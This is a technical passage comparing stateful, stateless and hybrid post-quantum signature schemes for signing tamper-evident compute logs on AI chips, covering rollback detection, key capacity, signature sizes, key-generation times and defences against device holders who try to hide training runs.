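| Occasional inspection | Too few leaves used | At the next visit | Yes, unless they share records |

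None of these arrangements detects a clone whose signatures stay hidden. The holder could let an idle chip submit a perfect log while a second device with the same key runs the real workload and keeps its entries private. To detect this, the verifier would need evidence from outside the log, such as a physical count of chips or measurements of the site's power use.

### What stays credible after a duplicate

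A verifier that finds a duplicate can still trust the entries before the branch, which are entries 1 to 4 in the example above. Reusing leaves 5 to 7 reveals nothing about the one-time keys of other leaves, and both branches contain the same first four entries. If the verifier already had those entries before the rollback, it has even more reason to trust them, because it would notice if a hidden branch replaced them.

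The verifier can also tell that the chip's key endorsed the lower branch, because leaf 8 has signed only once, as far as anyone knows, and its signature covers entries 5′, 6′ and 7′ through the hash chain. No later signature covers entries 5, 6 and 7, so an outsider might have forged one of them, unless the verifier received them before the rollback.

An auditor adding up a model's training should count the operations in both branches, not just the lower one. If the meter worked correctly, both branches may be true, just as the chip in the earlier example trained on Monday and sat idle on Tuesday. The auditor should treat the total as a minimum, because there may be other branches.

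The duplicate also shows that the chip's protection against rollback has failed at least once. The chip's later signatures may be genuine, but the verifier can't assume that the chip has only one history. The verifier should close the key and inspect the chip, and should enrol a new key only if the cause is clear. Cooper and colleagues consider key revocation procedures arguably even more important for stateful schemes than for others, because of the damage that reuse can do.

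The signatures don't show whether leaves were reused deliberately, although the pattern of reuse may suggest an answer. If 500 chips in one building each reuse a single leaf after the same power failure, a firmware bug is the likely cause. An accident is harder to believe if three chips each reuse 10,000 leaves during a period when the holder was under suspicion. A verifier could avoid judging intent by treating the chip-hours around any duplicate as unexplained. The holder would then gain nothing by calling a rollback an accident, but an honest holder would also have chip-hours treated as unexplained because of a manufacturer's bug.

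### Rollback with ECDSA or a stateless signer

LMS and XMSS are not the only schemes that depend on never using a secret twice. As Wiggers and colleagues note, ECDSA makes a similar demand. An ECDSA signer picks a secret number k, called a nonce, for each signature and computes

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n,

where z is the digest of the message, d is the private key, n is a public constant and r is a number that depends only on k. The signature consists of r and s.

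If the signer uses the same k for two different digests, r is the same in both signatures, and anyone can solve for the two secrets:

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod n, and then d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r mod n.

This takes a computer a fraction of a second and reveals the whole private key, so the attacker can sign any entry with any date. In LMS and XMSS, a reused bottom leaf exposes only one index.

A rollback makes an ECDSA signer repeat a nonce if the restored state includes random numbers the signer generated in advance. McGrew and colleagues mention that copied virtual machines have caused catastrophic failures of this kind with DSA, a close relative of ECDSA. But if the chip draws fresh randomness for each signature, or computes the nonce from the private key and the message, different entries get different nonces, and the rolled-back signer produces a second history whose signatures show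 no sign of a repeated nonce.

A stateless hash-based signer such as SLH-DSA behaves the same way. It has no counter, so it has no index to repeat. On the mailing list, Sorce praised SLH-DSA for having no critical failure when an operator restores a backup. For a log, the disadvantage is that a rollback may leave no trace in the signatures.

The designer can fix this by having the chip put a serial number in every signed entry. A rolled-back chip would then sign two different entries with the number 5,000, and a verifier that saw both would notice, as it would with LMS. The evidence would also be harder to deny, because two signatures from a stateless key do not help anyone forge a third. LMS and XMSS have the smaller advantage that every signature contains the leaf index, even if the designer forgot to number the entries or the verifier is not allowed to read them.

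## Signature size, key capacity and cost over a ten-year log

One LMS tree can sign an entry every minute for ten years, producing about 10 GB of signatures per chip. Hourly signing needs a smaller tree and produces about 155 MB. Signing every second exceeds the capacity of any single tree that NIST allows. Generating the key, which happens before the first entry, takes the most computation.

### The size of one signature

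In the format that McGrew and colleagues specify, an LMS signature contains a 4-byte leaf index and two 4-byte codes that identify the parameter sets. It also contains a randomizer, p chain values and h path nodes, each n bytes long, where n is the length of the hash. The signature is therefore 12 + n(1 + p + h) bytes long. An XMSS signature leaves out the two codes, so it takes 4 + n(1 + len + h) bytes, where len is the XMSS name for the number of chains. With a 256-bit hash (n = 32), base-256 digits (p = 34) and a tree of height 20, an LMS signature takes 12 + 32 × 55 = 1,772 bytes.

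Multi-tree signatures contain a set of chain values for every level. An XMSS^MT signature still has only one index and one randomizer. With d levels and total height h, it takes ⌈h/8⌉ + n(1 + d × len + h) bytes, where the first term is the index. An HSS signature contains a complete LMS signature for each level, the public key of each lower tree (56 bytes with a 256-bit hash) and a 4-byte level count.

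| Key | Hash | Digits | Signature in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, height 20 | 192 bits | Base 256 | 1,140 |
| LMS, height 20 | 256 bits | Base 256 | 1,772 |
| LMS, height 25 | 256 bits | Base 256 | 1,932 |
| LMS, height 25 | 256 bits | Base 16 | 2,988 |
| XMSS, height 20 | 256 bits | Base 16 | 2,820 |
| HSS, heights 10 and 15 | 256 bits | Base 256 | 3,124 |
| HSS, heights 10 and 15 | 256 bits | Base 16 | 5,236 |
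| XMSS^MT, total height 40 in two levels | 256 bits | Base 16 | 5,605 |

Published figures agree with these formulas. *Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (2025) gives the same 2,692 bytes for an XMSS signature at height 16. Fluhrer and Dang list 1,776 bytes for a signature from the LMS key of height 20 because they treat it as a one-level HSS key and include the level count.

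Extra capacity adds little to signature size. Raising the height from 20 to 25 multiplies the number of leaves by 32 but adds only 160 bytes. Digit size matters much more, since moving from base 16 to base 256 saves 1,056 bytes. A 192-bit hash makes signatures 35–40% shorter but offers less protection against a signer who prepares colliding log entries, so the calculations below use 256 bits.

### How long a tree lasts

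The table shows how many signatures a single tree of each NIST-approved height can make. The last column gives the shortest signing interval at which each tree would last ten years if restarts used up no leaves.

| Height | Scheme | Signatures | Shortest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | LMS | 32 | 114 days |
| 10 | Both | 1,024 | 3.6 days |
| 15 | LMS | 32,768 | 2.7 hours |
| 16 | XMSS | 65,536 | 80 minutes |
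| 20 | Both | 1,048,576 | 5 minutes |
| 25 | LMS | 33,554,432 | 9.4 seconds |

The hourly reference log needs about 87,700 signatures. An XMSS tree of height 16 would run out after seven and a half years, so both schemes need height 20. That height allows one signature every 301 seconds for ten years, so a log signed every five minutes would use its last leaf about 12 days before the ten years end.

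Signing once a minute for ten years takes 5.26 million leaves. An LMS tree of height 25 would last almost 64 years at that rate, but the largest XMSS tree would last only two, so an XMSS signer would need several keys in succession or a multi-tree key. The approved XMSS^MT keys have total heights of 20, 40 or 60. A total height of 20 gives no more capacity than a single XMSS tree, so the chip would need a multi-tree key with a total height of 40, which provides about 1.1 trillion signatures.

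At one signature a second, ten years require about 316 million signatures. The largest LMS tree would run out of leaves after 388 days. An HSS key with two levels of height 15 has 2³⁰ leaves, enough for 34 years.

### Storing the signatures

The following table multiplies signature sizes by the number of signatures in ten years. It leaves out the log entries themselves.

| Schedule | Key | One chip | 100,000 chips |
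|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | LMS, height 20, base 256 | 155 MB | 15.5 TB |
| Every hour | XMSS, height 20 | 247 MB | 24.7 TB |
| Every minute | LMS, height 25, base 256 | 10.2 GB | 1.0 PB |
| Every minute | HSS, heights 10 and 15, base 256 | 16.4 GB | 1.6 PB |
| Every minute | XMSS^MT, total height 40 in two levels | 29.5 GB | 2.9 PB |
| Every second | HSS, two levels of height 15, base 256 | 1.0 TB | 104 PB |

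One petabyte (PB), or a million gigabytes, would fit on about fifty 20-terabyte hard drives, a small addition to a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. If every chip sent a 1,932-byte signature each minute, the total network load would be about 26 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections can carry. The signer's protected memory is unlikely to hold 10 GB, but signatures are not secret, so the chip can store them elsewhere. The verifier should keep its own copy if it doubts that the device holder will preserve them.

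Neighbouring leaves share most of their path nodes, so an archive can also save space by storing each node only once. A signature from a tree of height 25 contains 25 path nodes, but a complete tree has only about two nodes per leaf. The average stored signature would therefore shrink from 1,932 to roughly 1,200 bytes, and the minute-by-minute log would need about 6.3 GB. The archive can rebuild the full signature whenever a standard verifier requires it.

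### Generating the key

Each LMS one-time public key takes p(2ʷ − 1) + 1 hash calls, where w is the number of bits per digit. The total for a tree of height h is therefore

2ʰ × (p(2ʷ − 1) + 1) + 2ʰ⁺¹ − 1.

At height 20 with base-16 digits, this comes to 1,048,576 × 1,006, or about 1.05 billion hash calls, plus 2 million for the tree. At height 25 with base-256 digits, the total is about 291 billion.

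The next table converts these counts into times for the three signers considered earlier for digest selection: one Xeon core at 3.3 million hash calls a second, a dedicated 100 MHz hash circuit at 1.5 million, and a small processor 100 times slower than the Xeon core. The circuit and the small processor are assumed examples. Deriving the secrets and hashing longer inputs would add about 10% to the base-16 times and less than 1% to the others.

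| Key | Hash calls | Xeon core | Hash circuit | Small processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, height 20, base 16 | 1.06 billion | 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 9 hours |
| LMS, height 20, base 256 | 9.1 billion | 46 minutes | 1.6 hours | 3 days |
| LMS, height 25, base 16 | 34 billion | 2.8 hours | 6 hours | 12 days |
| LMS, height 25, base 256 | 291 billion | 24 hours | 2.2 days | 102 days |

For a log signed every minute, using base-256 digits instead of base-16 would save 5.6 GB of storage per chip over ten years, but it would add almost two days to key generation on the hash circuit. A few gigabytes of disk space probably cost less than two days on a production line, so base 16 looks like the better choice unless the chip has several hash circuits. The one-time keys are independent, so ten circuits would generate them almost ten times faster.

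An AI accelerator could do the work much faster. If each hash took 1,000 operations, an H100 running at Shavit's estimated speed could compute the largest tree in less than a second. But using one would mean giving the secret seed or the one-time keys to hardware that the device holder can program, so the signer has to use its own slower circuits.

#### Measured times

Most published measurements of key generation use small XMSS trees. *Energy-Efficient Acceleration of Hash-Based Post-Quantum Cryptographic Schemes on Embedded Spatial Architectures* (Wu and Arafin, 2025) reports times for a tree of height 10 on several platforms, along with results from earlier work. A tree of height 20 has 1,024 times as many leaves, so the last column below shows the measured times multiplied by 1,024.

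| Platform | Height 10, measured | Height 20, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Small RISC-V processor, software only | 186 s | 53 hours |
| Small RISC-V processor with hash accelerators | 3.44 s | 59 minutes |
| Intel i9-14900K desktop processor | 1.11 s | 19 minutes |
| Fastest earlier FPGA design | 0.39 s | 7 minutes |
| AMD Versal chip with 395 small processing units | 0.13 s | 2 minutes |

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The scaled-up i9 result is close to four times the estimate above for LMS at the same height, which is consistent with XMSS needing about four times as many runs of the compression function. Wu and Arafin also estimate that the Versal chip used 3.9 joules, compared with 281 for the desktop processor. A log signer is unlikely to have an array as large as the Versal's, so the two RISC-V results are a more relevant comparison. Adding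 hash accelerators to the RISC-V system reduced the time by a factor of 54.

Newer hardware designs support several schemes with the same circuits. *Agile Acceleration of Stateful Hash Based Signatures in Hardware* (2022) describes an FPGA design for both LMS and XMSS that needs 20% more lookup tables, the basic logic blocks of an FPGA, than a version for XMSS alone. *A Unified Hardware Architecture for Stateful and Stateless Hash-Based Key/Signature Generations* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that also supports the stateless scheme SPHINCS+ and fits key generation and signing for all three schemes into 24,200 lookup tables.

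Zhang and colleagues compare designs by area-time product, which is a circuit's area multiplied by its running time. For LMS, their design's area-time product is up to 2.47 times lower for key generation and up to 4.12 times lower for signing than that of the best single-scheme designs. For XMSS, it is up to 6.61 times lower for key generation and up to 10.92 times lower for signing. A chip designer therefore doesn't have to choose between LMS and XMSS just to save circuit area.

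### Spreading the work over many trees

A multi-tree key lets the chip start signing much sooner. An HSS key with one upper tree of height 10 and lower trees of height 15, all with base-256 digits, has the same capacity as a single tree of height 25. Before its first signature, the chip computes only the upper tree and one lower tree, which takes about 293 million hash calls, or a little over three minutes on the hash circuit.

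The weekly-tree design from the discussion of forward security uses these heights but gives up that advantage, because the chip must create all 522 lower trees and sign their roots before it can erase the upper seed. With base-256 digits, this takes about 148 billion hash calls, or 27 hours on the hash circuit. With base-16 digits, it takes the 17 billion given earlier, or about three hours. Either figure is about half the work of a single tree of height 25 with the same digits, because the 522 lower trees together have about half as many leaves.

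The two versions of the weekly design have signatures of 3,124 and 5,236 bytes. All signatures from one week contain the same upper signature and lower public key, so the archive can store one copy of these per week. With base-256 digits, the rest of each signature takes 1,612 bytes, or 8.5 GB for the minute-by-minute log. A single tree of height 25 needs 10.2 GB because its paths have ten more nodes than the lower paths in the weekly design. Forward security therefore mainly increases the data transmitted with each signature, unless the verifier also accepts the weekly part separately.

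The chip could also use base-256 digits in the upper tree and base-16 digits in the lower ones. That would reduce the signature from 5,236 to 4,180 bytes and add only about 8 million hash calls to setup.

### Signing on the chip

The one-time signature takes about 500 hash calls with base-16 digits and 4,300 with base 256. The chip also has to supply the authentication path. *Private Key Size in Hash-based Signatures*, a post on the mailing list of the open hardware project Cryptech, describes the trade-off between memory and computation. A signer that stores only the seed has to recompute the tree for each signature, while one that stores the whole tree needs little computation to sign but has a very large private key. A signer can also store part of the tree and update it as it signs.

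With base-16 digits, a signer that stores only the seed of a height-25 tree would have to make 34 billion hash calls per signature. If this takes six hours, it cannot sign every minute. Storing every node would take about 2.1 GB. A simple compromise is to divide the tree into 8,192 smaller trees of height 12. The signer stores all the nodes above the smaller trees and all the nodes of the smaller tree it is using. With each signature, it also computes one leaf of the next smaller tree, so that tree is complete when the signer needs it.

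This arrangement needs about 1 MB of memory and one extra one-time public key per signature. With base-16 digits, each signature requires about 1,500 hash calls in total, which would take the hash circuit 1 millisecond and the small processor 46 milliseconds. With base 256, it requires about 13,000 calls, which would take 8.5 milliseconds and 0.4 seconds. Both devices could sign once a second with either base, so signing speed does not restrict the log once the chip has its key.

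### Checking the signatures

Romansky, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2025), in *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS*, timed verification on an x86 computer with liboqs, an open-source post-quantum cryptography library, averaging 1,000 runs for each parameter set. They did not time key generation or signing, because they had software updates in mind, where one central signer serves many devices.

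| Key, all with SHA-256 | Verification, millions of processor cycles |
|---|---|
| LMS, height 20, base 16 | 0.71 |
| LMS, height 20, base 256 | 6.82 |
| LMS, height 25, base 16 | 0.75 |
| XMSS, height 20 | 4.63 |
| XMSS^MT, total height 40 in two levels | 8.94 |
| ECDSA, for comparison | 0.23 |

XMSS took 6.5 times as long as LMS with the same digits, while McGrew and colleagues calculated a factor of four. Part of the difference may come from the library's code.

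The results for two-level LMS keys look less reliable. Verification took 28.17 million cycles with trees of heights 10 and 5, but only 11.53 million with two trees of height 20. Both keys use base-256 digits at both levels, so judging by the number of hashes, their times should differ by less than 1%. Romansky and colleagues report that three of the four parameter sets at height 25 failed to run, including the base-256 one. A designer considering a tree of height 25 should test the software first.

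A log verifier has plenty of time, so even the slower options are practical. On a 3 GHz core, checking all 5.26 million signatures of a minute-by-minute log would take about 22 minutes with base-16 digits. With base 256, it would take about 3.3 hours, if verification at height 25 is as fast as at height 20. Checking the logs of 100,000 chips on 1,000 cores would take about a day and a half with base 16 or two weeks with base 256.

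The verifier can also recompute the hash chain and check only the last signature of each week. Checking the whole fleet's 52 million end-of-week signatures would take one core about three days at the speed Romansky and colleagues measured for a two-level key with trees of heights 15 and 10. The verifier would still have to check the other signatures' leaf indexes for duplicates.

### One signature for many entries

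A signature is the same size whether it covers one entry or a million. A chip can therefore record an entry every minute and sign each hour's 60 entries together. At 100 bytes per entry, ten years of entries take 526 MB, and the hourly signatures add 155 MB. If the chip signed every entry separately, signatures would make up about 95% of the log.

Batching also makes very detailed logs possible. A chip that records an entry every second but signs once a minute needs the same LMS tree of height 25 as a chip that records and signs once a minute. Each 1,932-byte signature covers 60 entries, so it adds only about 32 bytes per entry.

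If the chip signs only the latest digest of the log's hash chain, a verifier who wants to check the first entry in an hourly batch also needs the next 59 entries. To reveal entries one at a time, the chip can put each batch in a small hash tree and sign its root. Sixty entries fit in a tree with 64 leaves, so the device holder can prove that an entry belongs to the batch with six hashes, or 192 bytes, and the other entries can stay confidential. This tree has no one-time keys and needs no state.

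#### What a failure can erase

If the chip keeps an unsigned batch and its digest only in volatile memory, a power failure just before an hourly signature erases almost an hour of records. A device holder could cut the power before every signature and run the chip without leaving any signed record of its work. The log would then show that the chip restarts every hour and never signs anything, which should lead to an inspection.

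The chip can prevent this loss by writing the latest digest to protected non-volatile memory after every entry, which it should do anyway to guard against deleted entries. After a restart, it signs the saved digest before resuming work. The device holder can still lose the entries, but cannot replace them with others that match the digest.

If the digest survives a restart, only a permanent failure leaves the last batch unsigned. Destroying chips on purpose would be an expensive way to cheat. At Shavit's speed estimate, hiding a training run of 10²⁵ operations this way would require destroying about 2.8 million H100s. Hourly signatures are therefore frequent enough to limit log losses from broken chips.

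Signing less often delays the discovery of rollback. A verifier that receives signatures promptly would notice a repeated leaf index within an hour instead of a minute. Between signatures, the chip could send the digest of each entry unsigned, but a holder who controls the network could replace it.

#### Sharing a signer between chips

A signer could also batch entries from several chips. With one signer for each eight-chip server, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need 12,500 keys, and signatures made every minute would take up 127 TB instead of 1 PB. But the signer would have to verify that each entry came from the chip it names. The entries would travel over wires the device holder can access, so every chip would need its own secret to authenticate them. Batching would therefore save cheap storage but add secrets that are difficult to protect.

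### Running out of one-time keys

Wiggers and colleagues suggest a warning when a chosen number of signatures remains, with an acknowledgement step that users can't easily skip. The user of a logging chip is the device holder, who may be happy for the signatures to run out, so the warning should go to the verifier instead.

The verifier can also calculate the remaining capacity from the latest leaf index and the height of the tree, without the holder's help. With a single LMS tree of height 20 and one signature per minute, a warning 90 days before the leaves run out would come when 129,600 remain.

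The chip then has to generate the next key before the old one runs out. With base-16 digits, this takes about 11 minutes on the hash circuit but 9 hours on the small processor, which must also keep signing meanwhile. The chip can then sign the new key with the old one, as in the key rotation described earlier. If it uses its last leaf before doing this, an inspector or the manufacturer has to confirm the new key in person or through some other trusted channel.

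Cooper and colleagues mention a certificate extension called Hash Of Root Key for distributing new public keys over time. A log could similarly register a hash of the second public key when the verifier accepts the first. Someone who later stole the first private key could not then replace it with a new key of their own. The chip would have to generate both keys at the start and protect both seeds, so this would not protect against a thief who extracted everything in the chip.

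#### Using up the keys on purpose

A device holder might want the key to run out, because that could give them an excuse for a gap in the log. If the signer accepted requests as fast as it could process them, the hash circuit could use all 33.5 million leaves of a base-256 tree in a little over three days, and all the leaves of a weekly tree in less than five minutes. Repeated restarts can also waste leaves if the signer reserves them in blocks.

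The signer can prevent the first attack by choosing when to sign and refusing requests from the host computer. It would still need to answer an inspector's challenge, which it could do by including the challenge in the next scheduled entry. Wiggers and colleagues suggest considering rate limits for keys that have a fixed number of signatures per time window. A log signer should have such a limit whatever kind of key it uses, and after a restart it should wait for the full interval before signing again. With a limit of one leaf a minute, exhausting a tree of height 25 would take more than 63 years.

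The verifier should also compare the leaf index with the schedule. If the holder signs every minute, the index should be about 526,000 after one year, plus any leaves lost in recorded restarts. If it is 2 million, nearly 1.5 million signatures are unaccounted for. The holder may have wasted them or used them to sign a second log. The verifier cannot tell which from the index, so it should investigate.

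Designers also have to decide what the chip does if it runs out of leaves. If it keeps working without signing, someone could exhaust the key to avoid the log. If it stops, an intruder who can waste leaves can shut down the data centre. A less drastic option is for the chip to batch entries and sign less often as its supply runs low. At one signature a day, the last 1,024 leaves would last 2.8 years. Each signature would still cover every entry since the previous one, and the verifier would have time to replace the key.

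## Stateless, lattice-based and hybrid alternatives

The chip can sign the same log with SLH-DSA or ML-DSA without recording which keys it has used, so rolling it back does not help anyone forge signatures. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, as LMS does, but its signatures are at least four times as long. ML-DSA signatures are only about 25% longer than those of LMS, but ML-DSA's security also depends on a lattice problem being hard to solve. Neither scheme is forward secure by itself, though a chip can easily add that property. Hybrid schemes handle accidental loss of state well, but they don't protect against a device holder who causes it on purpose.

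### SLH-DSA: so many keys that it needs no counter

NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), or FIPS 205, specifies SLH-DSA. The signer can compute at least 2⁶³ smaller signing keys from one seed in its private key. To sign a message, the signer hashes it with a randomizer, uses part of the digest to choose one of these keys, and signs the rest of the digest with it. The choice is effectively random, so the signer doesn't need to keep track of which keys it has used. A chip that signs the minute-by-minute reference log for ten years has about a one in 670,000 chance of choosing any key twice.

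Choosing a key twice would do little harm because these are few-time keys, of a type called FORS (forest of random subsets). In 128s, the parameter set with the shortest signatures, a FORS key consists of 14 small hash trees with 4,096 secret values each. The digest selects one secret in each tree, and the signer reveals those 14. If a forger has one signature from a FORS key and tries a random digest that selects the same key, the probability that the forger already has all 14 secrets needed is (1/4,096)¹⁴, or 2⁻¹⁶⁸. After two signatures, this rises to (2/4,096)¹⁴, or 2⁻¹⁵⁴. By comparison, two signatures from one LMS one-time key often leave only 40 to 60 bits of security.

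A rolled-back SLH-DSA signer therefore just makes a few more signatures with a key that can safely make 2⁶⁴. According to NIST, making that many would take 58 years at 10 billion signatures a second.

The disadvantage is size. A 128s signature contains the FORS signature and seven layers of one-time signatures and tree paths that link the FORS key to the public key. The standard has small ("s") and fast-signing ("f") parameter sets at three security levels:

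| Parameter set | Signature in bytes | Ten years, every minute | Ten years, every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128s | 7,856 | 41 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 128f | 17,088 | 90 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 192s | 16,224 | 85 GB | 1.4 GB |
| 192f | 35,664 | 188 GB | 3.1 GB |
| 256s | 29,792 | 157 GB | 2.6 GB |
| 256f | 49,856 | 262 GB | 4.4 GB |

Signing is also slow. *Smaller SLH-DSA*, a NIST presentation (Dang, 2025), puts a 128s signature at 2.2 million hash calls, compared with about 1,500 for LMS with base-16 digits. That would take 1.4 seconds on the 100 MHz hash circuit assumed earlier and 66 seconds on the small processor, which could therefore sign every hour but not every minute. Generating the key is much faster than for LMS because the signer computes only the top tree, which has 512 leaves. This takes about 290,000 hash calls, or 0.2 seconds on the hash circuit, compared with six hours for an LMS tree of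 height 25.

#### Smaller parameter sets

Few signers need 2⁶⁴ signatures, and a lower limit allows each signature to be shorter. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) describes six NIST parameter sets that are limited to 2²⁴ signatures per key and not meant for general use. The proposal was still a draft in late October, according to *RecHash* (Lizama-Pérez, 2026).

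Dang gives the planned signature sizes as 3,856, 7,752 and 14,944 bytes. The smallest would reduce the hourly log to 338 MB per chip, but each signature takes 1.45 billion hash calls, or about 16 minutes on the hash circuit. Fluhrer (2026), in *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets*, suggests storing some of the upper tree nodes with the private key. Storing 256 nodes (4 kilobytes) would reduce the signing time to a little over three minutes, which is fast enough for the hourly log but not for the minute-by-minute one.

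At one signature every three minutes, a chip would take about a century to reach the limit of 2²⁴ signatures, however often the holder rolled it back, so the limit does not require bringing back the counter. Exceeding the limit would also weaken the key only gradually. According to Dang's figures, the smallest parameter set still has 112 bits of security after about 160 million signatures.

A more serious concern for a log is that the key's owner might prepare one signature that is valid for two entries. NIST estimates that this takes about 2^((h + ka)/2) hashes, where h is the total height of the layered trees, k is the number of trees in a FORS key and a is their height. The formula gives 2¹¹⁵·⁵ hashes for 128s but only 2⁸³ for the planned 3,856-byte set, which 100,000 H100s could compute in about three years at the speeds assumed earlier. If a log used this set, the verifier would need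 to collect the 256-bit chain digest with each signature.

### ML-DSA: short signatures from a newer assumption

ML-DSA, which NIST published in 2024 as FIPS 204, is a revised version of a scheme called Dilithium. In simplified form, its public key consists of a matrix A and a vector

t = A·s₁ + s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are secret vectors with small entries. Without s₂, anyone could find s₁ with ordinary linear algebra. Adding the small error s₂ turns this into a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that this problem is hard even for quantum computers. The signer proceeds as follows:

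1. It picks a masking vector y and computes w = A·y.
2. It hashes the message together with the high-order digits of w to get a challenge c.
3. It computes z = y + c·s₁. If z could reveal something about s₁, it starts again with a new y.
4. It releases c and z as the signature.

The verifier computes A·z − c·t, which equals w − c·s₂. Because c·s₂ is small, the result has the same high-order digits as w, so the verifier can repeat the hash and check that it gives c.

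Signing two different messages with the same y would reveal the secret s₁, since z₁ − z₂ = (c₁ − c₂)·s₁. Repeating a nonce in ECDSA exposes the private key in a similar way. ML-DSA avoids this by computing y from the private key, the message and, optionally, fresh randomness. A different entry signed after a rollback therefore gets a different y.

The smallest version, ML-DSA-44, has a 1,312-byte public key and 2,420-byte signatures, according to a NIST presentation by Regenscheid (2026). Its signatures are shorter than those of a height-25 LMS tree with base-16 digits (2,988 bytes) but longer than those with base-256 digits (1,932 bytes). Signing every minute for ten years produces 12.7 GB of signatures, and there is no practical limit on the number of signatures. The NSA requires the largest version, whose signatures are nearly twice as long.

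ML-DSA also suits small processors. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) measured energy use on Raspberry Pi computers. ML-DSA-44 signing used 19–24% more energy than ECDSA on 32-bit models and 1.3% more on the Pi 4. SLH-DSA used so much more that the results needed a logarithmic scale. Valsorda (2026), in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, recommends ML-DSA-44 as the default signature scheme for developers with no special compliance rules.

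The main argument against ML-DSA is its lattice assumption. Ericsson's *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD (Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets)* (2026) notes that SLH-DSA relies only on a hash function, while ML-DSA also relies on lattice problems. Some European agencies require signers to combine ML-DSA with a traditional scheme during the transition, but no government requires this for SLH-DSA. Anthropic's recent result, which weakened the mathematical case for ML-DSA without breaking the scheme, illustrates the risk of depending on a newer assumption for ten years.

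A chip can greatly reduce this risk by signing with both schemes, for example every minute with ML-DSA and once a day with SLH-DSA. Even the small processor could produce the daily signature in 66 seconds. Each daily signature covers all earlier entries through the hash chain, and ten years of these signatures take up only 29 MB. If someone broke ML-DSA in 2035, only the entries since the latest SLH-DSA signature would depend on ML-DSA alone.

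### A new key for each period

A single ML-DSA or SLH-DSA key is not forward secure, because whoever steals it can sign an entry with any date. The remedy is to use a new key for each period:

1. During week 60, the chip signs entries with key 60.
2. Before the week ends, it generates key 61 at random and signs the new public key, together with the week number, with key 60. This signed statement is a certificate.
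3. It erases key 60 and continues with key 61.

A thief who breaks in during week 300 can steal only key 300. They cannot sign entries for week 60 or certify a false key for that week, because certifying one would require key 59. With ML-DSA-44, each certificate needs about 3,700 bytes for the new public key and the signature on it, so the 522 certificates for ten years take up less than 2 MB.

This design can also recover from a theft if the verifier registers each new key when the chip creates it. Suppose someone copies key 60 but then loses access to the chip. They can certify a rival key for week 61, but the verifier already has the genuine one. If all 522 seeds were instead generated in advance, a single theft would expose all the remaining weeks.

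The advantage of generating the keys in advance is that no key has to certify another. The chip can put the 522 public keys into an ordinary hash tree and give the verifier the root. A path of ten hashes, or 320 bytes, then proves that a weekly ML-DSA key belongs to the chip. If every log signature included the weekly key and its path, each would take 4,052 bytes. The hash circuit would take less than two minutes to generate all 522 keys for SLH-DSA-128s, compared with about three hours for the weekly LMS trees with base-16 digits.

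In *FROG*, Yavuz and Behnia (2022) studied a more elaborate construction that allows up to 2⁶⁴ signatures and changes the key after each one. Its signatures take 13,624 bytes with Dilithium, compared with 27,688 bytes for a 12-layer XMSS^MT key. A compute log needs far fewer signatures, so the simpler weekly design fits better.

#### Why a live root key weakens the protection

Designers may prefer one long-term root key that certifies every weekly key. The verifier then checks only one certificate per week, and the chip can replace a lost weekly key. But a root key that stays in the chip is as dangerous as a live upper seed in the weekly LMS design, because someone who steals it in week 300 can certify a false key for week 60.

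The verifier can limit this danger by keeping the first certificate it receives for each week and rejecting any other. This works only if the genuine certificate reaches the verifier before the theft, so it does not help a verifier that first sees the log years later.

### A stateless root above stateful trees

McGrew and colleagues considered a hybrid that protects against "unintentional copying" by combining stateless and stateful signatures. They describe its security as degrading gracefully when someone copies the key. Its signatures are longer than those of a purely stateful scheme, but shorter and faster to make than those of a purely stateless scheme.

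In one such hybrid, a stateless root key signs the roots of small LMS trees, and the chip generates a new tree from fresh randomness after every restart. If a technician restores an old backup or loads it into two chips, each chip starts with its own tree, so no one-time key signs twice. An exact copy of a running signer would still reuse one-time keys, but only until it finished the current tree.

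With SLH-DSA-128s at the root and LMS trees of height 10 with base-256 digits below it, a complete signature takes 9,364 bytes, more than an SLH-DSA signature alone. But the root's signature is the same for all 1,024 entries signed with a given LMS tree, so the archive needs only one copy of it per tree. The minute-by-minute log would then take 7.7 GB.

This hybrid limits the damage to the key but not to the log. A device holder can restore Sunday's state, restart the chip and obtain a second history for Monday. The second history uses a different LMS tree, so it contains no repeated leaf and no reused one-time key that an outsider could exploit. The verifier could notice the rollback only from protected serial numbers in the entries or from two certificates for the same period.

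A stateless root is more useful in a regulator's module that enrols many chips. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) recommends SLH-DSA for rare, high-value signatures, including those made by root keys above stateful keys. If an LMS root reused a leaf, an outsider could enrol a fictitious chip. An SLH-DSA root does not have this weakness, and its long signatures matter little because it signs only once per chip.

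### SHRINCS: a stateless fallback

*SHRINCS*, which Jonas Nick of the Bitcoin company Blockstream proposed in December 2025, gives each signer a stateful key and a stateless key. The signer's overall public key is a hash of the two individual public keys. The signer uses the stateful key while its state is intact and switches to the stateless key if it detects that the state has been lost, for example after the owner restores the seed from a backup.

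The stateful key is a lopsided XMSS tree in which the first leaf is just below the root, the second is one level lower, and so on. The q-th signature takes

min(292 + 16q, L) + 16 bytes,

where L is the length of a stateless signature. The first signature is therefore only 324 bytes long, which is ideal for a Bitcoin wallet that may use each key once or twice. With SLH-DSA-128s as the fallback, the stateful signatures become as long as the stateless ones after 472 signatures. A chip signing every minute would reach that point in less than eight hours. A log signer could use an ordinary LMS tree of height 25 instead, which would make every stateful signature about 1,960 bytes long.

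The fallback is safe if the chip notices the loss of state. A device holder who damages the stored state only makes the signatures longer and slower. But if the holder restores an old state that looks valid, the chip continues with the stateful key and reuses its leaves. Nick wrote on the forum that *SHRINCS* is mainly for dedicated devices whose users cannot interfere with the state, "intentionally or accidentally". That assumption fails if the device holder can roll back the chip's state.

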